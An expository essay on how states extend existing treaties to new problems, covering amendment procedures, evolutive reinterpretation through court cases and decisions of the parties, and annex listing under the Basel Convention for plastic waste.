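# Legal routes for extending an existing treaty to a new problem

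## What it takes to change the obligations of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties stay in force for decades, and problems appear that their drafters did not foresee, such as a new chemical, a new kind of waste, or a new use of the sea. The states that belong to the treaty, its parties, can then negotiate a new treaty or extend the one they have. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) cites an estimate that states modify one existing treaty for every two new ones that enter into force. Whether a change succeeds depends heavily on procedure, and the procedure depends on how treaties come to bind states.

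### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980. Negotiators first settle the wording, then fix it by adopting the text. Under Article 9, adoption needs the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

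After a text is adopted, each state must separately consent to be bound before it has to carry out what the text requires. A state can consent by signing if the treaty allows it, but often a government signs first and ratifies later, after its parliament has approved the text. Ratification is the formal act of consent. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same result, and "ratification" here means any of them. The state usually deposits its ratification with a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

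The treaty becomes binding (enters into force) when the conditions written into it are met, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. If it contains no such conditions, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The parties must then perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A government therefore has good reason to resolve any conflict with its domestic law before it ratifies. A state that has not consented has no obligations under the treaty (Article 34).

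A later change to a treaty needs fresh consent because each state ratified a particular text. If the other parties could rewrite that text at will, a state would be bound by obligations that its government had never seen and its parliament had never debated. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, adds the practical reason that rules imposed on unwilling states would be hard to enforce, since there is no strong international enforcement power.

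But Gehring also observes that states can give some of their consent in advance, by joining a treaty that contains a procedure for making new rules. Under the Charter of the United Nations, for example, an amendment binds every member once two thirds of the General Assembly have adopted it and two thirds of the members, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. So the practical issue is usually how early a state consents, and how much it then knows about what it is consenting to.

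### Adoption, entry into force and coverage

Any procedure for changing a treaty has to settle which states must agree before the wording is final (adoption), what must happen before the change binds anyone (entry into force), and which parties it then binds (coverage). These questions are easy to confuse, but a change can be adopted and enter into force without binding the states whose conduct it was meant to alter.

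Even a small amendment can cause problems if it binds only some of a treaty's parties. A 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child enlarged the convention's committee of experts from ten members to eighteen. It entered into force in November 2002, when two thirds of the parties had accepted it, but under the convention's terms it bound only the parties that had accepted it. The committee would have had eighteen members for those parties and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on all of them, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters.

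An amendment can also bind a state that neither voted for it nor ratified it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against. Once the states that voted for it have ratified it, it enters into force for every party, including those that abstained or were absent.

Many treaties require two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment but do not say when to count the parties. In that case, the UN Secretary-General, who is depositary for more than 500 treaties, calculates the two thirds from the membership at the time of acceptance. The UN handbook calls this practice the "moving target". If a treaty has 90 parties when they adopt an amendment, 60 acceptances would be enough at that membership. If membership then grows to 150, the amendment needs 100, and every new party that does not accept it makes the threshold harder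 to reach. The handbook recommends that treaties specify a fixed number of acceptances or base the proportion on the membership on the day of adoption.

### The default rules

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention apply where a treaty has no amendment rules of its own. Anyone proposing a change for all parties must notify every state that has consented to the treaty, and each of those states may take part in the decision on the proposal and in the negotiation. An amendment is an agreement, so the ordinary rules for making treaties govern it. Article 9 covers its adoption, and it enters into force on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented to it. Under Article 40(4), the amendment does not bind a party that does not join it.

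The result is two sets of obligations under one treaty. If states A and B accept an amendment and C does not, A and B owe each other the amended obligations, but each still deals with C under the original text. If D joins the treaty later, it becomes a party to the amended version with A and B and to the original version with C, unless it declares otherwise.

Bélanger and Morin measure how quickly this splits a treaty by counting pairs of parties. Six parties make fifteen pairs. If one party refuses an amendment, the old text still governs five of those pairs, and if two refuse, it governs nine, a majority. In a large treaty where exactly two thirds of the parties have accepted, the old text still governs about five ninths of all pairs (one minus the square of two thirds). The measure is crude because it exaggerates the damage where the obligation concerns what each state does at home, and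 understates it where the one state that refuses accounts for most of the activity. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of 20 substances added to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, India eight and China eleven.

Article 41 covers a narrower case, in which two or more parties change the treaty among themselves alone. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may still do so provided that the change leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and does not defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must generally tell the other parties first. Bélanger and Morin doubt that this procedure corresponds to any real diplomatic practice. The UN handbook does give modest examples in bilateral agreements that supplement a multilateral treaty, such as one between Spain and Romania on civil procedure.

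All these defaults apply only on points that the treaty's own clauses don't cover. A treaty may set out how its parties adopt amendments and leave entry into force and coverage to the general law. The UN convention on the assignment of receivables provides only for calling a conference to revise or amend it, and the conference must then work out the procedure. If a treaty has a detailed amendment clause for its articles but none for its annexes (the lists or technical schedules attached to it), the general rules govern changes to the annexes. For treaties that set up international organisations, the organisation's own rules take precedence. In practice, the Vienna Convention's amendment rules also cover treaties older than the convention, since the UN handbook treats those rules as a statement of customary law, which applies anyway.

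Drafters need to include such clauses in the original treaty, and Anthony Aust, in *Amendment*, tells them that it is too late to think about amendment afterwards. In a treaty with 190 parties, agreeing an amendment and bringing it into force can be as hard as concluding the original.

### Opting in, opting out and staying silent

Clauses that depart from the defaults mostly change what a government must do to stay outside a change. Under an opt-in rule, the change binds only parties that expressly accept it, so a government can stay out by doing nothing. Under an opt-out rule, it must object in time. Most opt-outs use tacit acceptance, in which silence until a deadline counts as consent. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals uses this procedure for new annexes. A party has one year from the depositary's notice to declare that it cannot accept the annex. After that year,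 the annex enters into force for every party that has made no such declaration, and a party that did object may later withdraw its objection.

Under some treaties, an objection can block an amendment for every party, not just the state that objects. Under a 1958 agreement on standards for vehicle parts, an amendment to a regulation fails for everyone if one state that applies the regulation objects within three months. Under a 1979 European wildlife convention, a change to the annexes takes effect unless a third of the parties object. A government therefore needs to know not only that a clause provides for "tacit acceptance" but also whether its objection would exempt only itself or stop the change altogether.

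The usual legal view of tacit acceptance is that a party that could have objected but did not has agreed by implication. Gehring thinks this reading preserves the principle of consent better than it describes what happens. Ordinarily each state must act before a new rule binds it. Under tacit acceptance, the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all parties, acts once, and states that are indifferent or inattentive become bound. Bélanger and Morin report that scholars disagree about whether this is regrettable. Some fear that countries with few diplomats may take on duties they never considered. Others welcome any escape from a system in which a single state can block everyone else. Both have a point, and the choice between them should probably depend on the content of the change. Missing the deadline to object matters little if the change concerns a reporting form, but a good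 deal if it bans a product the country exports.

### What treaties actually provide

Bélanger and Morin read 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment provisions in 335 of them, just under half. Some treaties have separate rules for separate parts, so the 335 contain 491 procedures, 163 of which apply only to annexes. The other 356 treaties can still be amended under the default rules.

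Parties had amended treaties with explicit rules 1.42 times on average, and treaties without them 0.10 times. Among treaties amended at least once, the averages were 5.58 and 2.33, a much smaller relative gap. Dividing the overall averages by these implies that parties had amended about 25% of the treaties with explicit rules and about 4% of the rest, so most of the difference is in whether parties amend a treaty at all.

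These averages show a correlation, but there are good reasons to doubt that the clause causes it. Negotiators are most likely to write an amendment procedure when they expect a treaty to need frequent change. Treaties with procedures also tend to have more parties, with a median of 13 against 6 for treaties without them, and a small group of governments may find it simpler to renegotiate a treaty than to amend it. The figures are consistent with Bélanger and Morin's conclusion that amendment procedures "are not ornamental", but they do not prove it.

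They then sort the procedures into four families, according to how much one unwilling party can do.

| Family | Power of one unwilling party | Procedures | Share | Average amendments per treaty | Median parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Can stop the change for everyone | 166 | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Can stop adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 100 | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
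| Soft majority | Can stay out but cannot stop the others | 193 | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | Can do neither: it accepts, leaves or finds itself bound | 30 | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

(Two procedures, whose wording leaves the adoption rule unclear, fall outside the four.)

A 2013 Arctic agreement on oil pollution has a hard veto. All parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it enters into force 120 days after the last of them reports that it has finished its domestic procedures. The international treaty on plant genetic resources has a soft veto. Its governing body adopts amendments by consensus, two thirds of the parties must ratify, and the amendment then applies only among those that have. According to Bélanger and Morin, a government under pressure from its peers may be tempted to join the consensus, knowing that it will never ratify.

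The UN climate convention of 1992 is a soft majority treaty. If efforts at consensus fail, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, which enters into force after three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. Hard majority clauses, under which an amendment also affects parties that have not accepted it, are rare. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, once enough members have ratified an amendment, the others must ratify it within 90 days or cease to be members. Sixteen of the thirty hard majority procedures have no such automatic exit and can bind a party that refused the amendment, though mostly on minor matters.

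More than half of all procedures thus give every party a veto over adoption or entry into force, and the survey found no trend towards looser procedures over time. Procedures written only for annexes are the exception, with 53 per cent belonging to the soft majority family. Parties have also amended the treaties in this family most often. But easier procedures do not always go with more amendments. Treaties with a soft veto have had fewer amendments on average than treaties with a hard veto, even though the hard veto is more demanding.

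The survey also found that treaties without amendment procedures tend to have parties with more unequal power. Bélanger and Morin measure this inequality as the richest party's share of the parties' combined GDP, minus the share it would have if all were equally rich. The median is 0.30 for these treaties and 0.23 for treaties with amendment procedures. Among treaties with procedures, those with a hard veto have the most unequal memberships. The United States and Russia appear disproportionately in hard veto treaties, whereas China leans towards soft majority treaties, partly because it has joined fewer agreements and mostly large ones. Bélanger and Morin suggest that powerful states prefer to keep their bargaining strength rather than let a voting rule dilute it. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and it calls for some caution because hard veto treaties are also the smallest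 and the data do not cleanly separate size from inequality. Still, anyone hoping to extend a treaty that includes a dominant power should expect to need that power's express agreement.

### Five routes, and how to compare them

A drafter facing a new problem would sensibly begin with whatever needs no ratification.

1. Reinterpretation: the parties agree, in words or by the way they consistently apply the treaty, that its existing text already covers the problem.
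2. Listing in an annex: the parties add the problem to a list or schedule by a procedure that is often easier than the one for the articles, as the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste did with plastic waste.
3. Adjustment: where the treaty already limits the activity but too loosely, the parties tighten the limit, and under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances such a decision binds every party without ratification.
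4. Amendment of the articles: the parties change the treaty's main text and, as a rule, each of them must ratify the change before it is bound.
5. A further agreement: states conclude a separate treaty under the existing one, called a protocol or an implementing agreement, which binds only those that ratify it, as with the agreement on high-seas biodiversity under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

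One way to compare the routes is by speed, which should be measured over three periods: from proposal to adoption, from adoption to entry into force, and from entry into force until the change covers the states that matter for the problem. A single figure can mislead badly. Tacit acceptance can reduce the wait after adoption to a fixed number of months, but it does not shorten the negotiations before adoption. An amendment that needs only twenty ratifications may enter into force quickly but never cover the states that matter, if the main producers of the harmful substance stay out.

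Legitimacy means the grounds on which states and their publics accept a new obligation. Consent is the most obvious ground, and it is stronger when a government knew what it was agreeing to. Domestic approval is a separate ground, since a government can consent abroad to something its parliament has never discussed, and the UN handbook warns that clauses binding all parties automatically may cause some of them legal difficulty at home. States also consider whether they had notice, a real part in the negotiation and time to object, which together make the procedure fair, and whether the new obligation fits the purpose for which they joined the treaty. A ratification is direct evidence of consent and often of domestic approval. Fair procedure and fit with purpose are less well documented, so evidence on them has to come from what states do afterwards, such as lodging objections, refusing to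 comply or withdrawing.

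## Reading the existing text to cover the new problem

Reinterpretation needs no ratification because the text stays as it is. A government considering this route can work through four questions in order:

1. Is the term generic, meaning that it describes a class of things or activities instead of naming particular ones?
2. Did the parties intend the treaty to last for a very long time, or without limit?
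3. Do all the parties agree on the new reading?
4. Does the new reading still interpret the text, or does it change the text?

No court has combined these four questions into a single test, and a government does not always need a good answer to all of them. A fairly narrow term may be enough if every party agrees. If some parties disagree, a generic term in a lasting treaty may still take on a new meaning, but a court will probably have to establish it. Either way, a reading that the words cannot support requires an amendment.

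### Terms that can change their meaning

Evolutive interpretation means reading a treaty term by its present meaning instead of the one it had when states concluded the treaty. The leading authority is *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), in which the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The Court is the UN's principal court and settles disputes between states.

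An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rica claimed that this right extended to carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade". It added that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant buying and selling goods. Boats were already carrying passengers profitably on the river then, but Nicaragua argued that nobody called that commerce.

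The Court rejected "with articles of trade" because it made the rest of the sentence meaningless. It then had to decide whether "comercio" kept its 1858 meaning. Interpretation starts from what the parties intended when they concluded the treaty, and in earlier cases the Court had kept the original meaning of terms such as "dispute" in an 1836 treaty concerning Morocco. But the parties may have intended a term's meaning to change over time. The Court presumes, as a general rule, that they did if they used a generic term in a treaty made for a very long period or without an end date. "Comercio" referred to a class of activity, and the 1858 treaty settled a boundary permanently. The present meaning therefore applied, and Costa Rica could carry passengers as long as the boat operator charged more than a token price.

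On this reasoning, a court that applies today's meaning still gives effect to the original consent. That is partly a fiction, since the negotiators of 1858 probably had no view on tourism. But the presumption has limits that a government can use. Costa Rica also argued that commerce included any contact between people, such as villagers visiting each other by river or officials bringing health care and schooling. The Court rejected this reading because it would have covered virtually every use of the river and left the words "for the purposes of commerce" with no effect.

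In the same judgment, the Court held that provisions limiting a state's sovereignty are to be interpreted like any others, rejecting the argument, which a reluctant government is likely to make, that they must be read narrowly.

A treaty leaves room for new interpretations mainly in words that describe something by its function or effect, such as "pollution" or "computer system", and very little in a named chemical, a tonnage or a date.

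### Agreement among all the parties

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any subsequent agreement between the parties on what the treaty means or how it applies (Article 31(3)(a)), and of subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on its meaning (Article 31(3)(b)). If the parties to a shipping treaty declare that "vessel" includes crewless ships, that is a subsequent agreement. If they make no declaration but all start registering such ships under the treaty, knowing that the others do the same, that may be subsequent practice.

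The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, completed thirteen conclusions on these two provisions in 2018. The General Assembly took note of them that December and annexed them to its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has since cited them.

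Under Conclusion 8, later agreements and practice can help show whether the parties originally meant a term to evolve, which connects them to the river case. Conclusion 10 defines agreement as a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. It need not be legally binding, so diplomats can reach it at an ordinary meeting. Not every party has to act, because silence can count as acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. A government that disagrees should therefore put its disagreement on record.

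Most reinterpretations are made through decisions of the conference of the parties, which conclusion 11 covers. A decision's effect depends primarily on the treaty and its rules of procedure. It is a subsequent agreement to the extent that it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means, regardless of its form or the procedure used to adopt it. Consensus, in which no delegation formally objects, can therefore be enough, but it isn't always, because delegations may have agreed only on a set of practical options for carrying out the treaty. Under conclusion 9, the weight of an agreement also depends on how clear and specific it is. A sentence such as "the parties agree that 'vessel' in Article 2 includes ships without a crew" carries far more weight than one inviting parties to consider the matter.

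These conditions mattered greatly in Australia's case against Japan, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2014. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan issued such permits for a programme in the Southern Ocean. Australia argued that research could involve killing only when no non-lethal method was available. It relied on resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission, on which every party has a seat. Australia described the resolutions and guidelines as both subsequent agreement and subsequent practice.

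The Court disagreed for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish the parties' agreement. In the resolutions that passed by consensus, the parties asked governments only to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, not to ban killing whenever they were. A stronger 1995 resolution, which would have limited killing to "exceptional circumstances", lacked consensus.

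The resolutions still had some effect. The Court accepted that a recommendation adopted by consensus or unanimously may be relevant to interpretation, and that the parties' duty to cooperate required Japan to give due regard to calls to assess non-lethal alternatives. Australia won the case by twelve votes to four because the design of Japan's programme was not reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, not because Australia had shown that the parties had agreed to a new reading. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* describes Japan's view that very narrow majorities had often carried the resolutions against its opposition, and that opponents of all whaling had, in effect, hijacked the Commission.

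### What a majority can still achieve

In May 2026 the International Court of Justice returned to the subject in an advisory opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards. Its 1948 convention on freedom of association does not mention strikes. From 1959 the ILO's committee of experts linked the convention to the right to strike. Other supervisory bodies came to share that view, but employers' representatives disputed it. In November 2023 the ILO's governing body asked the Court to decide.

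By ten votes to four, the Court found that the convention protects the right to strike. But it was as strict about subsequent practice as it had been with Australia. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but a number had clearly opposed it. The Court held that when parties take conflicting positions, it cannot infer an agreement between them under Article 31(3)(b). The supervisory bodies' statements did not count as subsequent practice, because that practice has to come from the parties.

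The practice of the majority still counted, but only as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. Interpreters use supplementary means mainly to confirm a meaning they have reached by other methods or to resolve an ambiguity. Practice under Article 32 does not have to show that all the parties agree. The Court used it to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the text, so the practice of a large majority can strengthen a good textual argument without replacing it.

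The main textual argument was that the convention lets workers' organisations "organise their administration and activities", and that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word. The Court added that strikes serve the convention's purpose. It also considered the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. All but eight parties to the labour convention are also parties to that covenant. The Court concluded that the covenants helped establish a common understanding among the parties.

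This last step is hard to reconcile with the finding on practice. Four parties that took part in the proceedings (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed the reading, and the Court noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland had made no reservation to the covenant's article on strikes. But a government can accept a right to strike under one treaty and, without contradicting itself, deny that another treaty contains it. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but argues that the Court should have supported it with stronger reasoning, in keeping with state consent.

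UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported that the judges stressed they had not determined the scope of the right or the conditions for using it. Such gaps are typical of reinterpretation. It can establish that a treaty covers a new subject, but a general term rarely supplies thresholds, deadlines or inspection rules for that subject.

### Where interpretation stops

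Even a reading that all the parties agree on can go further than interpretation allows. Under conclusion 7, subsequent agreements and practice may narrow, widen or otherwise settle the range of possible readings. The conclusion presumes that the parties intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend or modify it. It adds that states have not generally recognised any possibility of amending a treaty by practice alone.

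The presumption helps a conference that wants to clarify a term, because an opponent has to show that the decision amounts to an unratified amendment. It also restrains the conference, because an interpreter who can read a decision in two ways should prefer the reading that stays within the treaty's text.

How far parties can reinterpret a treaty before they are amending it is a matter of judgment. In the river case, the International Court of Justice said that the parties' practice can lead to a departure from their original intent, on the basis of their tacit agreement. If parties may depart from what the drafters intended but not contradict the text, this is compatible with the view that practice cannot amend a treaty. For example, parties to a treaty on "aircraft" could agree that it covers drones, but if the treaty defined an aircraft as a machine with a pilot on board, that agreement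 would contradict the definition.

States and treaty bodies have interpreted existing treaties for quite different purposes. The parties to the Basel Convention agreed on how to count ratifications of an amendment, and the parties to the treaties on dumping at sea resolved in 2008 that those treaties cover ocean fertilisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency began to use some new inspection methods under legal authority it already had. The committee of a cybercrime treaty has gone furthest in making interpretation routine.

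### Guidance notes on cybercrime

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. Papua New Guinea's accession in May 2026 brought the number of parties to 82, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

In December 2012 the committee of the parties decided to issue guidance notes, partly to keep up with changes in technology. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025) says that they explain how specific articles can address particular issues and that they reflect the parties' common understanding. The convention's wording justifies this approach, because its drafters deliberately chose generic terms like the one in the river case. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019) points out that the convention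 uses "technology-neutral language" so that its offences can also apply to later technology.

The first note dealt with the definition of a "computer system", a device that processes data automatically under the control of a program. The committee agreed that this includes smartphones and tablets, which hardly existed when states negotiated the convention. The convention does not use the term "botnet", which means a network of computers that criminals control remotely, so another note explains which existing offences someone commits by creating or using one. A later note does the same for ransomware. The Council of Europe counted 14 notes in its workplan for 2026–2027, or about one a year.

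The committee is now considering AI. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gave a group until the end of October 2026 to prepare a study of the links between AI, cybercrime and electronic evidence, with options for further action. Together with the committee of the Lanzarote Convention, which protects children against sexual exploitation, the committee has already stated that the existing offences are technology-neutral and apply to AI-generated abuse material, as AI Spectrum India's *Europe calls for stronger action on AI-driven child exploitation content* reported.

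These notes are probably the most efficient use of reinterpretation on record, but the conditions are favourable. The parties largely want the same thing, and a note usually confirms that they can already prosecute conduct they want to prosecute. A note also cannot create criminal liability. Prosecutors rely on national law, so if a country's statute is too narrow, its parliament has to change it. When the parties wanted new powers, such as sending requests directly to service providers in another country, they negotiated a protocol.

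A legal doubt also remains about the phrase "common understanding". It fits the definition in conclusion 10 almost word for word, but the parties must in fact share the understanding, and many of the 82 joined after the committee issued its first notes. A new party can read the notes before it accedes, and if it then raises no objection and applies the convention in the same way, it would have difficulty rejecting them later. A prudent committee would still ask new parties to confirm the notes.

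### Biological weapons and new science

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing or possessing biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. It contains no list of organisms. The convention is of unlimited duration, and its drafters expected change, so Article XII provided for a conference of the parties to review the convention's operation, taking account of new scientific and technological developments.

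In 1980, at the first review conference, the parties declared that Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent developments. In 1986, with genetic engineering well established, they agreed more specifically that Article I applied to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and that it covered synthetic analogues of toxins as well as natural toxins. In 1996 they added molecular biology and applications of genome studies, and by 2006 they were referring to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields. The parties adopted each declaration by consensus, and the repetition gives the declarations more weight under conclusion 9.

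The 1996 conference also had to choose openly between interpretation and amendment. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited. Iran proposed amending the convention to include use. The conference took note of the proposal but addressed its substance by declaring that any use for non-peaceful purposes would effectively violate Article I. This reading is sound, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. It also avoided an amendment that would have bound only the parties that accepted it and might have suggested that use was lawful for the rest.

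Because declarations require consensus, any party can block a new one. The review conference that began in 2001 broke down and ended in 2002 without a declaration on the articles, and the parties again failed to agree on one in 2022. The earlier understandings still stand after such failures, but newer science is covered only by their general wording. The declarations establish that a synthetic pathogen made for hostile purposes is illegal, but they have not given the convention an inspection system to find one.

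### A majority vote on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, and then only in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. One permitted purpose is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control", for which tear gas is the obvious example. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a mass hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which act on the central nervous system. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drugs. States then disagreed about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals.

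Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a campaign for a common position that lasted several years. In December 2021 the conference of the parties adopted an understanding that the aerosolised use of these drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The conference did not reach consensus, so it voted, with 85 parties in favour, 10 against and 33 abstaining. If consensus fails, the convention allows decisions on matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting. The supporters cast almost 90 per cent of the votes for and against but made up only about 44 per cent of the convention's 193 parties.

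Russia was the most prominent objector, and China and Iran also voted against the decision. They argued that it narrowed what the convention permits, so it was in effect an amendment and should have gone through the amendment procedure. This argument was powerful because 85 votes were more than enough for an interpretation, but an amendment to this convention fails if even one party votes against it.

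The supporters have the better case that the text allows this reading. The exception has always depended on the types and quantities of chemicals. Nobody can control the dose each person receives from a cloud of anaesthetic in a crowded room, so it is reasonable to conclude that these drugs, used in this way, are not of a type consistent with law enforcement. The objectors can answer that the drafters did not define law enforcement or exclude this class of chemicals, but later interpretation is meant to clarify undefined general terms.

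The objectors are right that the decision does not express the agreement of the parties, because ten parties voted against it. After the whaling judgment, it is very hard to call such a decision a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a). The 33 abstentions do not show agreement either, since a delegation that abstains takes no position. The decision is still a valid decision of the conference and good evidence of how 85 governments read the convention, which a court could use as a supplementary means of interpretation. Russia can still deny that the decision binds it, and the convention gives the other parties no right to take that dispute to the International Court of Justice without Russia's consent.

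### Readings by courts

A court can interpret a treaty even if the parties do not agree on what it means. In December 2022 a group of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea whether the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, obliges states to act on climate change. The convention does not mention greenhouse gases, but it defines marine pollution as the introduction by humans, directly or indirectly, of substances or energy into the sea with harmful effects. In May 2024 the tribunal found unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions meet this definition, since carbon dioxide is a substance, the heat it traps is energy, and both harm the oceans. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. The process took 17 months, far less than a climate amendment to the convention would have needed, and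 no large emitter could block it. But the opinion is advisory, and China had disputed the tribunal's power to give it. It sets a demanding standard of diligence but no emission limits. The parties can agree on a reading whenever they choose and make it as detailed as the text allows, while a court can only answer the question it is asked.

### Speed and legitimacy

Reinterpretation removes one of the three periods that make up speed and can remove another. The text is already in force, so there is no wait between adoption and entry into force. If every party agrees, the new reading also covers all of them at once. The time before adoption varies widely. A cybercrime note can go through a committee that meets regularly, whereas the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention normally issue their understandings about every five years. The chemical weapons decision came nineteen years after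 the Moscow siege, and still needed a vote. Much of the delay in treaty change comes from disagreement, which reinterpretation does not reduce.

The legitimacy of a new reading rests on the consent that states gave when they joined the treaty, so it is strongest when the reading is close to what they could have expected. The reading usually fits the treaty's purpose, since purpose is part of the test for interpretation. Domestic approval is the weak point, because a new reading may impose burdens at home without a vote in parliament. Some constitutions limit this. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, does not allow the government to develop a treaty beyond the programme that parliament approved. Few people would want a parliamentary vote on a clarification about smartphones, but more would want one on a reading that shut down an industry, even if the treaty's wording allowed it.

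The greatest practical risk is that a party will object. If a party does not ratify an amendment, it is at least clear that the old text governs its relations with the others. After a disputed reinterpretation, both sides claim to be complying with the same words, and nobody can settle the matter unless a court has jurisdiction. The objector may be the state whose conduct prompted the new reading, as Russia was. A government planning to use this route should therefore circulate the proposed wording early and find out who would object. If an important party will not accept it, the government must choose between a weaker text that everyone supports and a strong one that the objector can disregard. The whaling resolutions suggest that neither would carry much weight in court on its own. A government in that position may do better with tacit acceptance, if the treaty provides for it.

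## Listing the new problem in an annex

Many treaties state a general duty in their articles and list in an annex what it covers. The Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty with 191 parties, controls trade in the hazardous and other wastes listed in its annexes. If a new problem belongs on such a list, the parties can add it, and the duties in the articles then apply to it unchanged. This route works best when the treaty makes the list easier to change than the articles, often through tacit acceptance, which is also used to change many technical rules for ships.

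### The steps under the Basel Convention

The Basel Convention's *Amendments* page sets out the procedure under Articles 17 and 18:

1. A party sends a proposal to the secretariat. Only parties may do so.
2. The secretariat circulates the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The conference of the parties adopts the change by consensus or, as a last resort, by three quarters of the parties present and voting.
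4. The depositary notifies every party of the adoption.
5. A party that cannot accept the change has six months from that notice to object in writing.
6. When the six months end, the change binds every party that has not objected. An objector may accept it at any later time.

A change to the convention's articles needs ratifications instead, and a 1995 amendment banning hazardous waste exports from richer to poorer countries did not enter into force until December 2019.

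### Plastic waste

In 2016 China imported about half of the world's plastic scrap intended for recycling. It imposed strict import limits in 2017, and exports moved to other countries. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2020) noted concerns about whether those countries could safely dispose of the waste left over from recycling. Norway proposed bringing more plastic waste under the Basel Convention. The dates are in the records of the convention and its depositary.

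| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Norway submits its proposal | 12 October 2018 |
| Secretariat circulates it | 26 October 2018 |
| Conference adopts a revised text | May 2019 |
| Depositary notifies the parties | 24 September 2019 |
| Objection period ends and the change takes legal effect | 24 March 2020 |
| New entries apply | 1 January 2021 |
| Last objector accepts | 10 February 2022 |

The entries began to apply just under 27 months after the proposal. The secretariat circulated the text only three days before the deadline for the meeting that opened on 29 April 2019. A week's delay would have pushed the proposal to the following meeting, which did not hold its in-person session until June 2022.

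The convention relies on prior informed consent, meaning that the exporting country must notify the importing country and any transit countries, and the shipment may leave only once they agree. Before 2021, plastic waste needed this consent only if it was hazardous or came from households. The parties changed that with three entries, which the Basel Convention's questions and answers explain:

- A3210 covers hazardous plastic waste, such as plastic containing enough of a lead compound to be dangerous. It needs consent.
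- B3011 covers clean, sorted plastic on its way to environmentally sound recycling. The load must consist almost entirely of one type of plastic, or be a mixture of three common types (polyethylene, polypropylene and PET) that the recycler will process separately. It does not need consent.
- Y48 covers all other plastic waste. It needs consent.

Y48 made the largest difference because it made consent the default. A mixed or dirty load now needs consent even if it contains nothing hazardous. The entries do not ban the trade, and an importing country can still agree to it.

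Canada, China and Turkey objected within the six months, according to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2020). All three later accepted the amendments. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX to the Basel Convention* (2020) records China's acceptance on 10 December 2020. The BRS Secretariat's *Basel Convention’s Plastic Waste Amendments become mandatory for 186 States* (2021) confirms that Canada had also accepted by 1 January 2021, when the new entries began to apply. The parties had written that date into the entries themselves, which gave governments nine extra months to change their national rules. Turkey, whose domestic procedures were still under way, remained unbound by the new entries for another 13 months.

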